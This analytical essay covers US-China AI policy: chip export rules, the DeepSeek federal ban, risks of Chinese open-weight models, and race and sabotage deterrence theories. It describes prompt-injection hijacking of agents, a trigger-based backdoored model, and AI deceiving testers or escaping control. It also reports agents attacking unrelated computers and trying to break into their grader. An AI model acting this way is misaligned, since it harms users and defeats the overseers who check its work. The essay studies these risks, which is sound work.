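By November 2026 the argument over chips had divided the cabinet. Commerce issued the rule on rented compute but, unusually, distanced itself from it in the press release, which described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about delays at Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department in restricting some of Nvidia's exports to China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

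The quarrel was partly about Megaspeed, which Bessent said several agencies had wanted to put on a list of suspected smugglers. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell asked Lutnick why his department had done nothing after a classified warning about the company in May. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, INTC Stocks Ease Post 5-Day Rout*, the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales despite objections from other departments.

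Trump defended Lutnick and put off tougher limits before his trip to Shenzhen, saying, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." According to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, he told Fox News during the trip that he would let Nvidia sell Blackwells to China "in two years or three years", when something better had replaced them. He called the H200 "semi-obsolete". On 29 November he told reporters that China should not have access to Blackwells, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which is compatible with what he told Fox News if he meant "for now".

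Congress may decide first whether Nvidia can sell Blackwells to China. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, welcomed the November rule and said the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, have got their AI Overwatch Act into the final talks on the annual defence bill. It would bar Nvidia from selling Blackwells to China for at least 18 months, less time than Trump said he would wait.

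Trump's approach would keep China a generation or two behind in chip quality, but a lab can make up for older chips by using more of them. A Blackwell B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance of an H200, so 230,000 H200s can do about as much computation as 100,000 B200s, though they need more electricity and networking equipment. China's gain from buying Blackwells in 2028 or 2029 would therefore depend more on how many the US government lets Nvidia sell than on whether the chips are obsolete by then.

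## Should Chinese models be kept out of American and allied systems?

Besides restricting the chips that American companies can sell to Chinese labs, the US government has begun to limit American institutions' use of those labs' products, starting with DeepSeek's on government computers. The amount of danger such a rule removes depends a good deal on how people use the model.

### Three ways to use a Chinese model

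DeepSeek's app sends users' questions and other data to its servers in China. In 2025 the House Select Committee on China found that the company collects chat histories, device details and the way a person types, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025).

A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own machines sends no data to DeepSeek. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the open-source developer Hartford accuses the US government's testers of blurring the difference between running the model this way and using DeepSeek's own service. He adds that a company can also rent the model from a host it trusts, so that the host handles the data instead of DeepSeek.

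Other people use Chinese models without choosing to. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). A programmer who uses such a product has to trust its maker about where the model runs and how well anyone has tested it.

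| Use | Does the Chinese company receive the data? | Can it change or withdraw the model? | Do flaws in the weights matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own app or API | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its weights on the user's machines | No | No | Yes |
| Another firm's product built on the weights | Only if that firm sends it data | Usually not | Yes, unless further training removed them |

### The order against DeepSeek

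On 24 July 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), though CyberScoop dates his letter to 26 June. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The department made it public on 19 October.

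Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law to a 2017 directive that barred agencies from using Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus software. A council of officials from several departments investigates a supplier and may recommend excluding it. The supplier then has 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for military systems and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. A supplier can appeal to a federal court within 60 days. The first published order, in September 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss company.

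According to Crowell & Moring, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence gave no reasons for their own orders against DeepSeek. Mullin's statement is therefore the main public one of the government's case.

His order doesn't apply to private businesses or individuals unless they work for the government. Federal contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek on a contract and report any use they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

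Contractors probably bear most of the burden, because few civil servants were using DeepSeek. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* found in mid-2025 that many agencies had blocked it, and that the Agriculture Department had recorded one attempt to open it since January. Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state devices in early 2025, according to Inside Global Tech. But a contractor's help-desk tool may pass questions to several models, and the tool's supplier may not know that one of them is derived from a DeepSeek model.

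Agencies can ask for exceptions, but ExecutiveGov reports that the deadline is 60 days after Mullin issued the order, which would be 22 September. An agency that learned in October that a supplier relied on DeepSeek would have missed the deadline.

### What the House chairmen found

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a joint investigation, which they announced as *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Both are Republicans, and their party loses control of the House in January 2027, so their proposals will depend on the new majority.

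Over seven months the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, businesses and academics. The House Homeland Security Committee lists five findings, which in plainer words are:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
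2. Companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from American models, and American firms help supply the training data.
4. Beijing deliberately promotes open models to make other countries dependent, and Chinese labs have begun to charge for them.
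5. The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

The evidence for the first finding is good but imprecise. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, and DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of American requests on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026, counted in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairmen warn that such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter has no record of models that companies run themselves. But it also doesn't record what companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and it attracts customers who shop around. Its figures could therefore overstate or understate the use of Chinese models in the economy as a whole.

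The chairmen's twelve recommendations have five aims: to build an American alternative, find out which models organisations are running, share information about threats, punish illicit copying, and set lasting rules with allies. Their main proposals would ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They would also stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on the models, and extend existing restrictions beyond DeepSeek. They would still allow commercial uses such as Airbnb's use of Qwen to answer customers.

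### Data and political slant

Hosted services put users' data at risk. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that, according to Homeland Security's order, DeepSeek may track and digitally fingerprint its users, and what officials type could give Beijing useful intelligence. One question reveals little, but a few thousand from the same office would show what that office is working on. CyberScoop points out that some of these concerns could apply to American models too, since every hosted chatbot receives what its users type, but the difference for an American agency is which government can demand the records.

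The argument about data collection doesn't apply to model weights that a company runs on its own machines. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reported that in April 2026 Moolenaar said Chinese AI companies could give Beijing the data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere, but this is a danger only if Airbnb and Anysphere send them data.

Political slant is part of a model's weights, so it remains when a company hosts the model itself. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The House Select Committee had reported that DeepSeek's own chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on sensitive subjects 85 per cent of the time.

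How much censorship a user sees can depend on the language they use. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American company that tests a model only in English could miss a problem that its Chinese-speaking customers run into every day. Slant matters much more in a tool that summarises the news or helps pupils with history than in one that decides refunds for food deliveries.

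### Hijacked agents

An AI agent that reads outside messages can mistake text in them for an instruction. For example, a guest could hide a line in a message to a rental company telling its agent to email him another customer's address, and a hijacked agent would send it.

In a simulated office, CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. CAISI ran the weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the weakness also affects companies that never connect to DeepSeek's servers.

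But this vulnerability isn't a lasting feature of Chinese models. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American ones. The closed models ran with extra filters from their developers. A company using open weights would have to supply its own.

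American models aren't safe from hijacking either. In a public contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others. Requiring agents to pass a hijacking test would therefore protect an agency better than restricting models by country of origin. The test would keep out R1-0528, and might keep out some American models too.

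### Hidden behaviour

A lab could also train a model to behave well until it meets a particular trigger. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A buyer who didn't know the trigger could test such a model for months without discovering the behaviour.

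There is no well-documented public case of a Chinese lab planting a trigger on purpose. The nearest finding is CrowdStrike's report in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19 per cent of the time, and about 27 per cent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than sabotage. Even so, a customer could easily miss it, because few people mention Tibet when they test a coding assistant.

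Officials have sometimes claimed more than this. In April Moolenaar said that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", but the November report says only that ordinary evaluations "may not detect" differences. Homeland Security warned that DeepSeek's models may contain malware and cited research that had found critical vulnerabilities in the company's iPhone app, but flaws in an app are not evidence of anything wrong with the model weights.

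Uren calls the committees' account of the risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have problems that are hard to detect. DoorDash's precautions reassure him. The company treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, and accepts only secure file formats, which prevent a downloaded file from running its own code. It also checks each file's digital fingerprint, which proves that nobody altered the file after publication but not that the publisher was honest.

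The committees could fairly reply that Beijing has a motive to plant a trigger in software that runs American power stations, and could pressure a lab to do it. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is. For a power grid, even a small chance may justify paying more for another model, because the damage could be enormous. DoorDash risks much less, and its precautions would catch many of the mistakes that matter to it.

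### Dependence, and the comparison with Huawei

The chairmen compare Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which the House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 was a threat to American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

The economic side of the comparison holds up fairly well. Chinese labs also sell a good enough product at a price American rivals struggle to match. The chairmen say that state investment funds and subsidised compute help the labs bear their losses, and they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency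 ban* (Chan, 2026) mentions export limits proposed by Beijing, which could also keep some of the most advanced models from foreign customers.

The comparison is weaker on espionage and control. A mobile network carries other people's calls, and its operator depends on the manufacturer for repairs and software updates, which give the manufacturer access to the network. An open-weight model can run without contact with its developer. Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's own servers, though it can withhold the next version, and an old model gradually becomes less competitive. Kaspersky's software is a better comparison for DeepSeek's app, because it also sent information from users' computers to servers abroad.

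Replacing a model takes no physical work, unlike replacing a radio on a cell tower. The chairmen say it can still take months, which is plausible for Anysphere, since it would have to repeat its own training on a new base model. But they are right that finding a model can be harder than finding a radio. People can rename it, retrain it and put it inside another product, and the buyer may never learn where it came from. That is a good reason to require suppliers to disclose which models they use, which would also make any later ban much easier to enforce.

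### The case against bans, and an American alternative

The companies the committees questioned had ordinary reasons for choosing Chinese models. American models can cost up to 30 times more per token, and Airbnb said closed models offered "limited flexibility". A company can train an open model on its own records without sharing those records with any AI developer, Chinese or American. In a letter to DoorDash, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security in the summer, the chairmen conceded that companies may want alternatives to a few closed suppliers.

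The factor of 30 exaggerates the saving for many buyers. A cheap model may need more tokens to finish a job, and a buyer who can manage with a weaker model can choose a cheaper American one. In 2025 CAISI found an American model that matched DeepSeek's best and cost 35 per cent less on average. But by spring 2026, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper on most of CAISI's tests than the American model closest to it in price and ability.

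Both the chairmen and Uren want the United States to develop better open-weight models. Companies are evidently willing to use a good American model when it is free. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. On those figures, gpt-oss had at least about twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

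However, somebody has to pay for the next open American model. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from closed models, and a free model nearly as good would take customers from them. The government could supply compute to companies that publish their weights, or promise to buy services from them. This policy would ease the worry about dependence on China but would not limit the spread of hacking tools, because criminals could download an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

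### The blacklisting that didn't happen

While some departments were removing DeepSeek from their computers, another held off on blacklisting the company. In 2025 a committee of several departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and other companies to the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The official who had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military, a State Department official according to Reuters, had also said that it tried to obtain banned chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

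By June 2026 the Commerce Department had not published the listing. Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control office, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. The department had added nobody to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) connects the delay to Trump's upcoming meeting with Xi. That connection is likely but not established, because Reuters' sources spoke only of tensions in general.

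Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would have made it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would have done little to keep its models out of the United States. Z.ai is on the list, and American developers still download its models' weights. A listing would also have been a much more public insult to Beijing than a government purchasing rule.

### What other governments have done

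In February 2025 South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Other governments acted at about the same time, and in Europe privacy regulators were often the first to act.

| Place | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The privacy regulator orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data |
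| Taiwan | January–February 2025 | The government bars public bodies from using DeepSeek |
| Australia | February 2025 | The government bans DeepSeek from federal systems and devices |
| South Korea | February–April 2025 | The privacy regulator has new downloads of the app suspended |
| Germany | June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner asks Apple and Google to remove the app |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | The government bars state bodies from using DeepSeek's products |

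The Italian, German and South Korean regulators relied on privacy law, under which a company can return to the market if it changes how it handles data. DeepSeek did this in South Korea, where downloads resumed after about two months. Taiwan and Australia acted on security grounds, and their bans include no similar way for a company to have them lifted.

The Czech cybersecurity agency made an exception for DeepSeek's open models when an organisation runs them locally, without contact with the company's servers. Homeland Security's civilian order has no such general exception. If an agency worries only about where its data goes, the Czech rule addresses that concern and lets the agency keep a cheap model. The broader American rule makes sense only if the agency also distrusts the model's weights, but then it is odd that the order names only DeepSeek and leaves out Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

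## Should the United States seek a decisive lead, or would that provoke its rival?

American limits on chips and on Chinese models help preserve a lead in AI, but Americans disagree about how large that lead should be and what it is for. Some want to stay ahead in AI much as they want to stay ahead in aircraft or medicines. Others want a lead so large that no rival could challenge the United States again. Critics of this second goal think pursuing it could start the war its supporters hope to prevent.

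### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive lead in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He extended recent trends in computing power and training methods and concluded that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. A company could then run an enormous number of automated researchers at once, who might make a decade of progress in a year or less.

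He expected these researchers to build superintelligence, and superintelligence to design new weapons. He pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with much newer technology needed about 100 hours on the ground to defeat one of the world's largest armies. He thought a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive, perhaps even against a nuclear power.

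Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make the technology safer. If a new model starts deceiving its testers, a developer who is two years ahead can stop and fix it, while one who is only two months ahead has to choose between fixing it and staying ahead. Once the lead was secure, he wanted the United States to offer China a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission mainly proposed long government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for the supplies they need, rather than a secret laboratory like the original project's.

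The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", describes a race to have the largest AI ecosystem. It argues that the winner will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. A government could do all of this without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

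### Does a lead turn into power?

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the assumptions that AI progress compounds, that the leader can turn it into military power, and that the world is safer with a democracy in the lead.

If an American lab automated its research seven months before a Chinese lab, and automation made progress ten times as fast (both numbers are invented), the American lab would make 70 months of progress at the old rate, or nearly six years' worth, by the time the Chinese lab automated. It would still be only seven months ahead by the calendar, so its lead would be decisive only if someone could do something irreversible in that time. The lead would also shrink if the improvements ran out or a spy copied the model.

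The second assumption is harder to defend. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Aschenbrenner's supporters could reply that America had few bombs at the time, and that superintelligence would improve every weapon instead of adding one. But the United States would still have to build those weapons. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why people who talk about a lead pay so little attention to manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. A brilliant drone design is of little use to a country that can't mass-produce it, and China is very good at mass production.

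Some people outside the government also believe that a democratic lead is safer. In a 2026 paper on possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules for it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's policy papers to religious doctrine, which believers hold with great confidence and won't test against contrary evidence. The comparison is unkind, but Anthropic's claim does need an argument about how a democracy would behave with power that nobody else could check.

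In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND described five problems that AGI could pose for national security: a sudden "wonder weapon", a slower shift in the balance of power, amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability while countries compete. They warned that a plan to solve one can ignore or worsen another. A crash programme, for example, addresses the threat of a wonder weapon but would probably increase instability.

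### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the race for the sake of argument and ask what a well-informed Chinese government would do. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, Beijing would see an American project as a threat to its survival. The American argument for racing would then also be a reason for China to attack the project before it succeeded, as in the model of preventive war.

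China could do this without starting a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, and gamble that the United States would limit its response. Having a smaller option could make an attack more likely, because leaders might think they could control what followed. American advocates have also given Beijing grounds for alarm. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

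*Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reverses the roles. In its scenario, China's public models are about six months ahead of American ones, and the few remaining American informants can't tell how much better China's secret models are. An American president in that position would surely hear from advisers who wanted to act before it was too late.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, but they find a problem with each. The project might stay secret, though they think a project of the necessary size could hardly do so. The race might be so close that the rival still expects to win, but then the United States wouldn't have the secure lead that was its reason for racing. Finally, the rival might not understand what superintelligence could do. That would make it less likely to attack, but also less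 likely to build superintelligence first, so the United States would have less need to hurry.

Even if nobody attacked, the winner could lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. To provide a decisive advantage, the AI would also have to improve too quickly for rivals to respond, which would leave its developers just as little time to test it.

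The third danger, a political one, is that the few people in control of such a system would gain enormous power at home as well as abroad, having developed it quickly and in secret, without consulting the public. Aschenbrenner's supporters could answer that Chinese leaders face even fewer checks. That is a good reason to prefer an American winner if somebody has to win.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against a race to build superintelligence. It is much weaker against the Action Plan's kind of race, as they acknowledge, because a country can keep a general technological advantage without threatening to disarm anyone. But the same data centres serve both purposes, so a Chinese official can't be sure which race the Americans are running.

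### Would each side hold back if the other did?

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it knew the other would. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Which game the two countries are playing depends largely on how dangerous racing is.

Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and a disaster, such as a war or an uncontrollable AI, is worth −50 to each side. If both countries hold back, each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. For simplicity, the chance of disaster, p, is the same whether one country races or both do. A country that races alone then has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) − 50p.

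With p at 10 per cent, racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint is worth 0, so a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. With p at 20 per cent, racing alone is worth −2, so a country would hold back if it knew its rival would too. But if the rival races, holding back is worth −18 and racing is worth −10. A country should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will too.

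| Chance of disaster | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | −5 | −14 | None is enough |
| 20% | −2 | −10 | −18 | 80% |
| 30% | −8 | −15 | −22 | 47% |
| 40% | −14 | −20 | −26 | 30% |

With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the chance of disaster exceeds one in six. Two officials can accept all of Katzke and Futerman's reasoning and still disagree about racing because one puts the chance at 10 per cent and the other at 30, though neither has much evidence for their estimate. Even at 20 per cent, holding back requires more confidence in the rival than Washington and Beijing have in each other, so any agreement would depend on verification.

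*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller model in which one country can be ahead. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the outcome depends on four factors: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Depending on these, both countries pause, both race, or both would pause if they could trust each other. In the fourth case, which the paper calls "Subversion", the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up.

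### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also reject an American Manhattan Project, but they think threats are more likely than trust to prevent one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Weeks earlier, Wang had published a full-page advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The advertisement is compatible with the paper, in which the three men oppose a bid for a monopoly but want the United States to compete hard in chips, drones and the wider economy.

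"Superintelligence Strategy" calls its idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It begins when a state starts a project that could lead to superintelligence, most likely through an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people. The paper gives the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies together sped up research only tenfold, they would do a decade's work in a year.

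The state's rivals find out, probably by spying. They reason that everyone is in danger if the state loses control of its AI, and that the state can dominate them if it keeps control. Either way they have a motive to stop the project, so they sabotage it, starting with covert methods and escalating if those fail. The state can predict this, so if the theory is right, it never starts the project.

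| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages, break into their phones, watch their buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal weights, spoil training runs, make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Delete code, disable data centres or their power supply |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or power plants |
| Wider conflict | Hit many data centres, threaten targets unrelated to AI |

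For the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, each side has to know what the other would not tolerate and how it would respond. Otherwise a government might mistake an attack on a training run for the start of a war. Each side also has to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat would persuade states to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site obeys the rules. They also propose putting large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

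They hope the standoff will eventually give way to slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence, with an agreement to share the benefits.

They say they do not advocate attacking other countries' data centres, and compare themselves to analysts who described nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. This is only partly convincing, because they also recommend that states develop more cyberattacks for use against AI projects, and a state that took this advice would change the situation they describe.

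### Where the threat could fail

Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an attack, which everyone can see, whereas under MAIM they threaten to punish research, so a government has to decide when research has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI merely helps, but a lab can move from one to the other by handing over one more task each week. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI's ability to build its own successors was already starting to speed up progress across the industry. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, listing the definition of thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no permanent solution. But they also claimed in 2025 that MAIM already described the relationship between the AI powers, and if so, neither power seems to have told the other where its limit is.

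Spies would have to supply most of the information, since satellite images don't show what a data centre is training. Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage is easy for now, because a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But they also want better security to keep powerful models away from terrorists, and that would make it harder for a rival government to reassure itself by spying.

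Covert sabotage has a different weakness, which is that it may not deter a lab that doesn't know it was attacked. Proponents count the frequent failure of training runs as an advantage because it gives attackers cover. But a lab that blames its own code will fix it and try again, having lost only time. A government could announce that it is able to break in, as nuclear powers announce that they have submarines without revealing where they are, but this would be harder to prove. A navy can test a missile in public without losing its submarine, whereas a hacker who demonstrates a flaw usually loses the use of it once the victim repairs the software.

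Hendrycks and colleagues argue convincingly that burying a huge data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. But they deal mainly with projects housed in a single facility, and a developer could spread its work over many sites and keep copies of its weights elsewhere.

The sabotage may be less mutual than the name suggests because of the gap in compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones. Chinese saboteurs would have to destroy about 94 per cent of the American total to make the two sides equal. They could interrupt one training run by destroying far less, but the Americans could restart it somewhere else. American saboteurs would have a much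 smaller target in China.

A fast-moving project also leaves little time to respond. Suppose an AI project is improving ten times as fast as today, spies need two months to confirm what it is doing, and leaders need another month to decide. By then the project will have made as much progress as it would in two and a half years at today's rate. Rivals would know this in advance, so they would feel pressure to act early, when the evidence is weakest. Hendrycks and colleagues say that rivals would disable a project before it nears completion, and preparing attacks beforehand would save some time. But preparation doesn't help much if rivals are wrong about what the project is doing.

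Wrong guesses matter more higher up the escalation ladder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary", and hackers may have enough openings for now. But Washington is urging its labs to close those openings, partly in response to Chinese copying.

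Such a crisis would also come on top of older disputes, such as the one over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Taiwan's factories make the chips for most leading American models, so a Chinese blockade would harm American AI even if that wasn't its purpose, and an American president might have to guess whether it was.

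MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning than as a plan for lasting peace. An American crash programme would give China strong reasons to interfere, and China could probably delay it. It is much less clear that China could stop the programme, or that either side would recognise when the other was about to use force.

### "Every month counts"

The race with China also affects what Americans are willing to regulate at home. David Sacks estimated that the United States leads by six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts," as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. According to NDTV, Sacks argued that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 showed that America should not slow AI development with excessive regulation.

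Some rules would delay American labs more than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main demands of AI safety campaigners would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, which is small compared with America's tenfold or greater advantage in compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier example about chips, losing 2 per cent of it would set a lab back about three days.

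A rule that made companies test a finished model for several months before release would reduce their sales, but their researchers could keep working on the next model during the delay. ChinaTalk suggests that such a delay might even preserve the lead, because Chinese labs would have to wait longer for new American models to copy. Limits on compute or automated research, by contrast, would slow the research itself. Sacks's argument applies mainly to these limits, and few of the rules that American politicians had proposed before 2026 were of this kind.

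In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. In 2023 he had thought one made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

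Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with almost the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November.

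Amodei accepts much of Sacks's reasoning. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wants to widen the lead too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his methods: tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation.

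The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days. Trump did not, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) agrees with him. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Zvi) instead complains that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race. Anthropic is also preparing to go public, and strict rules can favour firms that are already large.

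*Who gets to set AI's speed?* places Amodei's essay in the "Subversion" case of the race model, since he expects China to sprint while America pauses and wants export controls to prevent it. But in that model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and limiting its chips doesn't make it more afraid. Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI accidents with Beijing. If the model is right, sharing information deserves more attention than chips, though better evidence about accidents would frighten Chinese officials only if they believed it.

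### What a lead of seven months could buy

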